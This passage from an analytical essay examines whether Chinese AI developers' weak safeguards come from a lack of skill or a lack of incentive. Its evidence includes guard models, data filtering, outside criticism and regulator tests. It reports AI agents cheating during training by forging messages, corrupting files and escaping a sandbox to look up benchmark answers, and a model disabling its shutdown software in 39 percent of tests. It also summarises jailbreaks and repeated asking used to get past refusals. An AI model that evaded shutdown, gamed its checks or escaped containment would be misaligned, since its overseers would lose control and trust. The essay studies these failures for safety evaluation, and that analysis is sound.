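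This complicates the comparison with Muon, because a developer may absorb ideas about training quickly but ideas about safety slowly. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fall so far behind that it no longer recognizes opportunities there. Outsiders could mistake such a firm's ignorance for indifference. But firms build knowledge where they expect to profit from it. If Alibaba or Tencent lacks safety researchers in 2026, after years of public argument about the dangers of AI, then much of its current lack of know-how comes from an earlier lack of incentive. A regulator who wanted results within a month would still have to deal with the lack of know-how.

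How far this excuses a developer depends on the method. Muon required substantial research before it worked in a large model, but a guard model mostly requires tuning. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A guard that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless requests, or about 111 for every dangerous one it catches. Reducing those false alarms without missing more dangerous requests takes tacit skill, which Chinese developers have had years to acquire by filtering political content, though not content about pathogens.

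Installation can be inconvenient too. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *qwen3 guard stream*, the streaming guard works only with older versions of a widely used software library, and users must agree to run code that comes with the model, which a cautious security team might object to. These problems could delay a company by a few weeks, but hardly by a year, and the 2 percent of extra computing isn't much of an obstacle either.

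A developer has a better excuse for not using a guard model if the model doesn't cover the risks it cares about. Qwen3Guard has no category for pathogens, so a developer worried about them would have to collect its own examples and retrain the guard. Newer guards may make this easier. Mistral's Shieldstral screens text and images against rules written in plain language, The Next Web reported, so a developer could try writing a rule about pathogens instead. A company that releases its weights might also think a filter on its own website does little good.

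### Methods that stay in the weights

A developer with that objection could use methods that change the model itself. The Qwen team tried this by having a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer harmful requests and jailbreaks, and rewarding the answers that Qwen3Guard judged safe. This reward alone pushed the model's refusal rate to 96.6 percent, so the team changed it to also favour helpful answers and penalise refusals. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of the model's answers that an independent guard judged safe then rose from the original 64.7 percent to 98.1 percent, and its refusal rate fell from the original 12.9 percent to 5.3 percent. A larger Qwen model rated only 86.5 percent of the answers safe.

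The method lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 55.9 to 51.2 when reasoning was switched on. A company that advertises its benchmark scores would notice a loss of almost five points. Like other refusal training, the method is also often easy to undo for anyone who has the weights.

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data lasts longer. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models did well on general tests and knew much less about those threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing knowledge. Filtering took less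 than 1 percent of the computing work. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the conversation or that it finds by searching the web.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data suits an open-weight developer, because people who download the model can't switch the protection off, and it adds little to the cost of training. But choosing what to remove takes skill, and an unskilled team could easily delete much of ordinary microbiology or miss the most dangerous protocols. The lag between publication and adoption is also hard to measure. *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, and a developer that has only updated an older model since then has had no chance to use it. The observer should therefore check the data section of the first report on a model that the company trained from scratch after that date. Chinese developers already have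 to consider unlawful content in their training data, so a report that describes removing obscene text but doesn't mention pathogens would be modest evidence that the developer lacks the incentive rather than the know-how.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a safety training stage between pretraining and post-training, again with Qwen3 models. With its default recipe, in which the model generates its own training material, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 76.0 on nine general benchmarks, compared with 64.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Developers may therefore not have to give up capability to use the method. The paper came out in October 2026, so it is too early to fault anyone for not adopting it.

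### DeepSeek and agents that cheat

DeepSeek has put serious work into one safety problem that directly hurts its products. Developers train agents by giving them tasks and rewarding them when they pass an automatic check. Some agents pass the check without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer in a leftover file. Researchers call this reward hacking. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) notes that agents across the industry have accessed unauthorised information, tried to evade monitoring, and broken out of their test environments to attack outside systems.

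*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes DeepSeek's training system, which creates about three million sandboxes a day in a single unit. Agents searched log files for answers, forged messages to the program that relays their commands, and tried to overwrite the program that runs those commands. After DeepSeek restricted access to the files, one agent tried to read a protected file by swapping its contents with another file's, which corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Other agents scanned the network for places to download existing solutions.

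DeepSeek's engineers responded with two kinds of control. One limits which files and internal channels an agent's programs can access, even when the agent has full administrator rights inside its sandbox. The other gives each sandbox a list of permitted network addresses, which can change between stages of a task. Both rely on AppArmor and eBPF, which have been free parts of Linux for more than a decade. DeepSeek evidently knows how to find free security tools and fit them into a very large system.

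DeepSeek also had a strong commercial reason to prevent cheating. An agent that copies a solution hasn't learned to program, so cheating wastes DeepSeek's computing power and gives it a worse product. DeepSeek's effort to prevent cheating and its weak protection against misuse in 2025 are what we would expect from a company that can do safety work and does the kind that is profitable. The same pattern may hold elsewhere. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another agent model, describes similar protections: removing answers from the environment, blocking forbidden actions, and discarding the records of agents that cheated. Its stated reason is also that cheating contaminates the training.

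But containing agents and judging biology questions are different skills, so DeepSeek could still lack know-how about misuse. It is also unclear how well the controls work. Huang and colleagues say the controls address only part of the problem, and their experiments measure speed and memory, not how often agents still cheat.

Outside tests of a model trained on this system gave mixed results. The Beijing group Fangcun AI found DeepSeek V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models in several respects, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. But when the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. Explicitly instructing it to allow the shutdown cut that to 2 percent. Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, and nobody knows how much of the improvement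 came from the sandbox controls.

Chinese developers' use of *CheatBench* could provide more evidence. Phan and colleagues released it publicly in September 2026, so any developer can now measure how often its agents cheat and publish the result. A Chinese developer that did so by April 2027 would match the seven months Moonshot took with Muon.

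## Tracking what developers change after outside criticism

Outside critics tell a developer what is wrong with its model, usually on a date that anyone can look up, so an observer can track what the developer does in response. A developer might never notice the release of a useful guard model, but it is unlikely to miss newspaper reports that its own chatbot writes ransomware.

### How to run the test

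The observer first records what the critic found, when the developer learned of it and when the public did. The record should include the critic's requests, the language they were written in, and whether the critic tested downloaded weights or the developer's website. The observer then lists everything the developer said or changed afterwards. Finally, the observer repeats the test on both the developer's next model and the old one, since a change in the testing software could shift the results for both.

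Developers respond to criticism in several ways, and some responses are much more informative than others.

| Response | How an outsider can recognise it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The developer makes no statement and the same requests still work | Weak incentives, or a repair still under way |
| Denial | The developer disputes the test or replies that every model has the fault | Very little, since denial is cheap for everyone |
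| Disclosure | The developer publishes its own tests or describes its safeguards | It can run those tests, but it may have changed nothing |
| Patch to the hosted service | The website blocks requests that a downloaded copy of the model still answers | It can build a filter |
| Change in training | The next set of weights behaves differently | It can change the model itself and was willing to pay for that |

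How quickly a developer responds also helps show whether it lacked skill or incentive. If a critic publishes a jailbreak that people have used for two years and the developer blocks it within three days, the developer probably already had the skill but lacked a reason to use it, because three days is too short to learn a new skill. If the developer instead works on the problem for six months, describes two attempts and still fails, it more likely lacks the skill.

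A quick repair can also be superficial. Suppose a tester has 200 jailbreaks of the same kind, publishes half of them and keeps the rest secret. At first, the chatbot blocks 20 of each hundred. If it later blocks 95 of the published ones but only 22 of the secret ones, the developer has only blocked the published list. If it also blocks 80 of the secret ones, the developer has fixed most of the underlying weakness.

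Models also improve for reasons unrelated to criticism. Suppose a criticised company's refusal rate rises from 40 to 70 percent, while a similar but uncriticised company's rate rises from 40 to 65 percent. The criticism then probably accounts for about 5 of the 30 points.

### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and outsiders soon found that it would help with crimes. Takashi Yoshikawa, who works for a security company in Tokyo, got it to write source code for ransomware, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *DeepSeek AI Model Generates Information Usable in Crime* (2025). The response included a note against using the code maliciously. ChatGPT and other models refused the same instructions. A team at the American security firm Palo Alto Networks got R1 to explain how to make Molotov cocktails and how to write a program that steals login details.

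The Palo Alto team thought DeepSeek had probably prioritized speed to market over security. That is the incentive explanation, but the team was guessing from outside the company.

The next models are more informative. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May and V3.1 in August, so it had two chances to fix this weakness in training. When CAISI tested all three models that September, the best of them still complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, and V3.1 was no better.

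DeepSeek did respond to peer reviewers, adding details about R1's safety to the paper that Nature published in September 2025. Few large language models had been through peer review at the time. The paper describes an external "risk control system" that screens conversations on DeepSeek's own service. According to DeepSeek, R1 alone was moderately safe compared with other leading models, and the risk control system made it safer.

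The reviewers could hold up a paper that DeepSeek wanted to publish, while the security firms could only embarrass the company. DeepSeek gave the reviewers safety information within months, which modestly favours the incentive explanation, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5. The ratio can't be much higher, because running a model through public lists of harmful questions takes far less skill than finding out whether the model could help someone culture a pathogen.

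Critics are less clearly responsible for the risk control system. A public chatbot in China needs some kind of filter to pass the CAC's tests, so DeepSeek may have had this one before anyone complained about ransomware. The paper is good evidence that the filter existed by September 2025, but an observer would need tests of DeepSeek's website from before and after the company installed the filter to call it a repair.

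Other Chinese engineers soon showed that much of the fault in the weights could be fixed. In the same month as the Nature paper, Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a retrained version of R1. It blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of malicious request and stayed within 1 percent of the original on tests of knowledge and reasoning, according to *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025). DeepSeek doesn't appear to have taken part. So eight months after R1 came out, engineers in China could make it refuse plainly worded malicious requests with almost no loss of ability, and DeepSeek could have hired such people or copied their work.

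R1-Safe did worse against disguised requests, withstanding only a little over 40 percent of jailbreak attempts, even though Huawei is rich and built the model specifically to be safe. That looks like a serious attempt that fell short, which suggests Huawei lacked the know-how to prevent jailbreaks. But its main aim was to meet the government's rules on toxic, politically sensitive and illegal content, and it may have stopped once the model was good enough for that.

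DeepSeek's models were much more capable by 2026, but their safeguards had not improved as much. Import AI (2026) reports that UK AISI ran V4-Pro through 70 tests of narrow hacking skills and found that it performed somewhere between two American models from August and November 2025. In July, Colville's newsletter, AI Under Heaven, summarized another UK AISI finding, that a user could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again.

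That weakness should be easy to reduce, at least on DeepSeek's own website. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If it refuses a request 70 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has an 83 percent chance of getting an answer. A separate guard model can be set to give the same request the same verdict every time, so repeating the question doesn't help. DeepSeek almost certainly knows how to install one. If repeating a request still worked on its website months after the finding, that would be fairly strong evidence of weak incentives, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 3. DeepSeek has a better excuse for the weights it releases, since users can switch off any guard that comes with them.

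DeepSeek has described in some detail how it stops agents from cheating during training, but it has its own reason to stop them, because cheating wastes its computing power. Another fault in R1 would allow a similar comparison. Researchers at Peking University found that the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" could make R1 reason endlessly, according to ChinAI (2026), a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. DeepSeek pays for the computing when this happens on its service, whereas the ransomware harms other people. An observer could compare how long DeepSeek took to fix each fault. The endless reasoning is probably easier to fix, because limiting the length of answers would stop it, so only a large difference in speed would be informative.

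DeepSeek may be starting to change. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that a DeepSeek researcher told a conference in November 2026 that open-source release could amplify AI's safety problems and that the lab was exploring whether to restrict some capabilities. The researcher added that all AI models carry security risks, whether open or closed. So far DeepSeek has only acknowledged the risks, while playing them down a little. Its next set of weights will show whether it acted on them.

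### Kimi K3 and the two institutes

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The institutes gave K3 access to a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms.

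A second test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But K3 didn't reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in an average of 20.

The institutes also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The test didn't compare the two countries' safeguards, because the institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what those models could do.

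Moonshot published the weights on schedule, four days after the assessment. According to TechInformed, the licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large users to display its brand. Those terms protect Moonshot's revenue and reputation but would do little to deter a hacker.

Postponing a release takes no engineering skill, so a lack of know-how doesn't explain well why Moonshot kept to its date. Only weeks later, Z.ai postponed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. But Moonshot had just four days to reverse a public promise, and it could easily have read the assessment as reassuring, since the institutes' first finding was that K3 was well behind the American models. UK AISI was more concerned about open models in general, warning that their growing hacking skills create "a persistent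 and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### What Moonshot changed in October

Three months later, on 23 October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights, which few developers have done.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced this to security material in the data for an intermediate stage of training, and to security tasks in the later stage, where the model learns by trial and reward. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, the compiled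 program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice.

| Model | Share of flaws exploited on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. When Moonshot announced the figures, nobody outside the company had verified them, though a company that wanted only to look responsible would probably have chosen a more flattering comparison.

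Moonshot has some safety know-how. Its engineers found where a dangerous skill came from, removed part of the cause, measured the effect against an unfiltered version and published a disappointing result. They changed the training, which is the most demanding response in the earlier table, and did so one model after the criticism.

It is less clear whether Moonshot could have removed more of the model's hacking ability. According to Colville, the company concluded that better general coding data had by itself made the model better at hacking. If so, removing much more of the ability might have required making the model a worse programmer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises a score of 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4, and the company would have been reluctant to lose that. Filtering worked much better in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments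 on biological threats, perhaps because a model can do without knowledge of pathogens more easily than a programmer can do without an understanding of bugs. An observer could learn a lot from the unfiltered version's coding scores, because if the two versions program equally well, Moonshot might have been able to remove more with little loss of programming ability.

Moonshot's own standard requires little more. The company wants to avoid publishing weights for a model that is better at hacking than any existing one, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. UK AISI's measurements suggest that open developers can easily meet this standard. On narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were level with closed models released four to seven months before them, so neither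 would have needed any filtering to pass. The standard also becomes looser whenever an American company releases a model that is better at hacking.

But the standard may have mattered for K3.1 Pro. Colville reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 leads the released model by only 3 points on one important cyber benchmark. If the lead is similar on Moonshot's own test, Mythos 5 would score about 84, and the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would have scored higher. In that case, Moonshot would have filtered just enough to keep its promise.

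Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting small teams check old software that nobody has reviewed for years. That is a sensible argument for releasing a model that can find flaws, but a weaker one for leaving out refusals. Moonshot reduced what K3.1 Pro could do but seems to have changed nothing about what it refuses. Colville reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest cyber score of any open-weight model and noted that, unlike Alibaba's Qwen models, it never refused a question on safety grounds. The institutes had complained in July that K3's safeguards didn't stop offensive work.

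Training K3.1 Pro to refuse requests would still be useful in Moonshot's own apps, where users can't remove the refusals as they can with open weights. Alibaba and Z.ai have both trained models to refuse at least the most obviously harmful requests, which is routine work. Moonshot can train a model of nearly three trillion parameters, so it very likely could do this too.

### What prompted the limits

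The two institutes criticised K3 in July, and Moonshot's next model came with limits, but this sequence doesn't show that the criticism led to the limits. Moonshot was under pressure from several directions between July and October, and the reason it gave was a general principle, not a reply to any critic.

In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. K3 drew more scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot therefore has good reasons to look responsible in Washington.

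Moonshot also had reasons to look responsible in Beijing. On 16 October, two ministries proposed export controls that would require licences for most very large models and ban the export of AI with strong offensive abilities. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists what the ban would cover, including high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and self-replication. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Moonshot announced its limits a week after the draft and published the weights on 5 November, while the ministries were still taking comments.

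A week is too short to remove data from two stages of training and retrain the model, so the published draft can't have been the original cause. But Moonshot may have known the draft was coming. By 7 July, before K3 was released, Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). If Moonshot was among those companies, it had more than three months' warning.

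Finding out when Moonshot began the filtering could narrow down the cause. If the filtering began before 23 July, the institutes' assessment didn't cause it. If the filtering began in August, the assessment and the sandbox escape become more likely causes. Moonshot's engineers know the date, and a technical report might reveal it.

Almost all of these possible causes are incentives. Moonshot could also have learned something about its model from the assessment, but it had an internal test of the same skill and could measure the problem itself. So the episode somewhat favours the incentive explanation, whichever pressure was decisive. For the missing refusals, a likelihood ratio of about 2 seems fair. For the incomplete removal of hacking ability, the ratio should be close to 1, because a lack of skill and a reluctance to lose coding ability would both produce the 81 percent result.

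The institutes could get better evidence by giving K3.1 Pro the tests they gave K3, but they would need more than ten attempts at the simulated network. A model with a 10 percent chance of completing the attack has about a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, so a fall from one success to none would be almost no evidence of a change. A higher score wouldn't prove that the limits had failed either, since K3.1 Pro is a more capable model overall. It would be more useful to record whether K3.1 Pro still attempts every attack.

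### CAICT's anonymous grades

Foreign testers can embarrass a Chinese company but have little power over it. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, is closer to the officials who do. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models for security. Two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu, according to ChinAI. It rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

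The detailed results were poor. AI Safety in China reported that testers without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced attack techniques, and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. American testers were reporting similar findings about DeepSeek at the time, so Chinese developers cannot easily dismiss the American results as propaganda.

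CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, however. A customer who wanted to avoid the two high-risk models couldn't tell which they were.

Although the grades were anonymous, at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been graded medium or worse, because 11 of the 15 models were graded medium or high and DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six between them. The totals don't show how DeepSeek did, since its two models could have been the best or the worst in the test.

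Anonymous results can still put some pressure on developers. CAICT knows the companies' names, and the ministry above it can presumably get them. A company that got a bad grade might fear a worse one next year, or a new rule for the whole industry. But no penalty follows automatically. According to ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has explained that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular adversarial testing and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

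Anonymous tests help distinguish between the two explanations because they mostly just give a company information, whereas public criticism also embarrasses it. If CAICT privately tells Alibaba which attacks worked, Alibaba's engineers learn as much as they would from a newspaper story, but its customers learn nothing. In the earlier model, k falls and b hardly changes, so Keen, which lacks skill, should improve a lot, while Able, which lacks incentive, should barely change. This depends on how much detail CAICT gives each company, which outsiders would have to ask about.

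CAICT's next tests could show which happened. Its 2026 programme includes the security of coding models again, so it could publish the same percentages for the companies' newer models. If the share of attempts that produce working attack code fell from 32.7 percent to 10 percent, without any new rule or press reports naming the companies, the know-how explanation would gain some support. But CAICT might test different companies, or more large models and fewer small ones, and the average could change even if no developer had improved. It could solve this by giving each company a permanent code name, so readers could follow "Company B" from year to year without knowing who it was.

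### From anonymous grades to certificates

In February 2026, CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 added a category for frontier safety, which covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness in models and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for specific industries such as energy and finance. The results published in 2025 had covered only hallucinations (confident false statements) and coding models.

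The expansion is mostly a plan so far. AI Safety in China noted that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, and that it was unclear when the rest would follow. The first results of the year covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. We would expect roughly this pattern from companies whose regulator has spent years checking what their models say and has only recently started to worry about the actions they take.

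CAICT's priorities may also weaken the message. In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger severe but unlikely in the near term. The report didn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks. It did describe a test of DeepSeek's R1 with the payments company Ant Group, in which 6 percent of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. A developer that reads the report for hints about what the government wants would probably fix its model's visible reasoning before it hired experts on biological risks.

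The 2026 tests could put more pressure on companies because they come with certificates, which name the recipient even if the failures stay anonymous. Companies register their products, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues the certificates and publicises results.

In theory, this can also expose the weak companies. Suppose five companies would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Once the best one advertises its score, customers will assume the other four average 40. The company with 70 then gains by advertising too, which lowers the assumed average of the remaining three to 30, and so on until only the worst company has a reason not to advertise. But this requires customers who know about the certificates and care about them. It also works poorly if a certificate shows only a pass, because a company that scored 61 then looks the same as one that scored 90.

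An observer can check which certificate categories each company enters. Once CAICT offers a frontier-safety test, a developer that registers for the coding and smartphone tests but not that one may expect to fail or may see nothing to gain. If it later enters because a big customer or a ministry has asked for the certificate, and passes within a few weeks, it probably stayed out earlier because it saw nothing to gain.

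## Comparing Chinese safety research with released products

Chinese developers can learn about safety without waiting for foreign critics or a regulator's anonymous grades, because universities and state laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai publish research on it every week. If a safeguard works in a paper from a nearby laboratory but is missing from a developer's models, the know-how exists in China. The developer may still lack it, which raises the question of why it didn't hire the researchers who have it.

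### How to run the test

The observer first lists the Chinese groups that publish on alignment and frontier risk. Concordia AI, which also runs the risk monitor, describes a simple way to do this in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia looked at the last two or three names on each paper, since these people probably guided the work. It listed a group if one of its researchers was among those names on at least three papers in about a year.

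The observer then picks methods that worked in those groups' papers, preferably ones with public code or data, and looks for them in the main models of Chinese companies. Technical reports and tests of the companies' websites help with this, as they do with guard models. Author lists also help, because researchers often take the methods they invented with them when they change jobs.

A developer is more likely to know about a method that its own staff invented. ByteDance's Responsible AI team published two early papers on "unlearning", which means training a finished model to stop producing a chosen kind of material. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, listed one of them among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. If Doubao does not use unlearning, ByteDance could hardly claim that nobody in the company had heard of it. But the researchers behind this work were in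 the United States, which is why Concordia left them off its map of Chinese research groups. Doubao's engineers may have less contact with these colleagues than with professors in Beijing, so they may not know about the method.

### How much safety research China produces

Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in the six months before its May 2024 report, up from six a month in the seven months before that. By mid-2026, its database was growing by 50 to 60 papers a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz guesses that English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month, so China's output may be several times smaller, but not hundreds of times smaller.

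For the 2024 edition, Concordia counted only papers and preprints that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied large models or AI for science. The count leaves out safety work on smaller models, but it includes work on watermarking and deepfake detection, so a large part of the total may have little to do with pathogens or loss of control.

Most of the authors seem to work at universities. Concordia's 2024 list of 11 key groups was mainly academic, though it included ByteDance's team and Microsoft's Asian research laboratory. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating frontier risks, and none of its 21 authors lists an affiliation with a company that makes leading models.

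Anyone measuring the share of papers with company authors should first choose a counting rule. In a hypothetical month with 55 papers, company employees might appear anywhere in the author lists of 12 but among the last two or three names on only 4. The company share would be 22 percent under the loose rule and 7 percent under the strict one. The strict rule is better for this purpose because a summer intern at Tencent can list the company as an affiliation on a paper that no one else at Tencent has read.

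Developers publish much less about their own models. The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. It found safety results for a specific model in 31 cases, and the results appeared at or before launch in only nine of those. Concordia's review of ten major companies was more favorable, finding that five had recently published a safety evaluation with a model. Both findings can be true, because a company that publishes an evaluation with one model may not do so with the next.

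The companies had safety tests they could run. According to the review of 2024 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Concordia had recorded more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of that year, and at least three government-backed institutions were publishing tests for frontier risks.

### Shanghai AI Lab and the 45-degree line

Shanghai AI Lab is a good place to look for research that reaches companies. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes helping the Chinese AI industry as one of the lab's primary aims. The lab also runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, which includes some safety tests.

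In July 2025 the lab and Concordia published a framework for managing frontier risks. It covers the setting in which a model runs, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. A "red line" marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a "yellow line" is an early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where the developer can release it normally. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards, and the developer should stop if a model crosses the red line.

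Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) then tested recent models against these lines in seven areas. No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or for deception and scheming. For biological and chemical risks, the lab couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it wanted more detailed work before saying more.

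Shanghai AI Lab's February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added harder hacking scenarios and tests of agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. It also proposed and tried out some remedies. But the five areas it covers don't include biological or chemical risks. The lab might have left them out for secrecy or lack of time. Still, if one of China's strongest safety groups found biology the hardest area to judge, a national know-how gap is quite plausible in biological testing, though much less so in hacking tests.

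The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed the 45-degree line, along which safety keeps pace with capability. Labenz thinks it also implies that there is little point in making safeguards much stronger than today's capabilities require. A developer that believes it is a year behind the Americans could use it to justify doing less safety work.

The line is also hard to use as a measurement. A model that scores 60 on capability and 50 on safety is below it. If the testers switch to easier safety questions and the model scores 65, it is above the line, even though the model hasn't changed.

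In July 2025 the lab released SafeWork-R1, an attempt to build a model on this principle. The lab started with Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and retrained it in stages, using automatic checkers to reward safe answers. It reported that scores on safety tests rose by about 47 percent on average, with no loss of general ability. These figures are the lab's own, but since the base model was Alibaba's, Alibaba was well placed to check them and copy the method.

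### From the lab's framework to Z.ai

For more than a year, the framework seems to have had little effect on what companies published. In late 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* compared the lab with the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, international safety promises from 2024, and reported that none of those companies had fulfilled them.

In November 2026, Z.ai staff helped adapt the second version of the lab's framework to open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.ai. They adopt the lab's red and yellow lines, but argue that an open-weight developer should set more conservative warning levels because it can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. They leave loss of control out of their list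 of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

That links research to a developer, but so far only on paper. About sixteen months passed between the first framework and this document, whereas Z.ai had a finished model using Muon, a training method, seven months after Muon was published. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the framework, since an engineer can adopt an optimiser like Muon without asking the company's lawyers. But Z.ai did not have to invent the framework, and Concordia was willing to help.

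The next few GLM models will be more informative. If Z.ai publishes where each one stands relative to the yellow lines, it will have applied the framework to a product. If it publishes nothing about hacking, which the lab has already shown how to test, a lack of know-how would be a poor explanation, because three Z.ai employees helped write the framework. That explanation would be more plausible for biology, where the lab itself was unsure.

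### Peking University's data

Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University publishes some of China's best-known alignment work, including a method that observers can look for in released products. Developers usually train chatbots with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting which ones people prefer, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that score highly. A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, so a very helpful answer can score well despite being dangerous.

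The group's answer, published in 2023 as Safe RLHF, was to have people judge the two qualities separately. One model learns a reward R for helpfulness and another learns a cost C, which is above zero when an answer is harmful. The chatbot then trains to make the average of R as large as possible while keeping the average of C at or below zero. In practice it maximises

R − λ·C

where λ is a penalty that rises as long as the answers are too harmful on average. Suppose a thorough answer has R = 5 and C = 2, and a cautious one has R = 3 and C = −1. With λ at 0.5, the thorough answer wins by 4 to 3.5. Once λ reaches 1, the cautious answer wins by 4 to 3. After three rounds of this on a 7-billion-parameter model, harmful answers to the group's test questions fell from about 53 percent to about 2.5 percent.

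In July 2023 the group also released BeaverTails, a collection of more than 330,000 questions and answers with safety labels. Two months later Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, released its model Baichuan 2. According to the company's technical report, BeaverTails inspired Baichuan's own test of harmless answers. Several of the Peking University researchers co-wrote that report. Alibaba's Qwen team later used BeaverTails and the Safe RLHF data to test Qwen3Guard, the guard model behind a service Alibaba sells.

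So academic safety work can reach a Chinese company within two months, and its authors can move there with it. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies lack know-how because they and universities don't talk to each other.

However, the safety research that reached products mostly concerned content safety. Baichuan's test covered subjects such as discrimination, insults, illegal content and "sensitive topics", which a company has to cover for its filing with the CAC anyway. BeaverTails has 14 categories of harm, including weapons and terrorism, but none specifically for pathogens, so a company that copied it faithfully would have the same gap. Its licence also forbids commercial use, so a company would need permission to train a product on the data. If an observer finds no trace of BeaverTails in a chatbot's training, the reason may be the licence rather than indifference.

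### Fudan's test of self-replication

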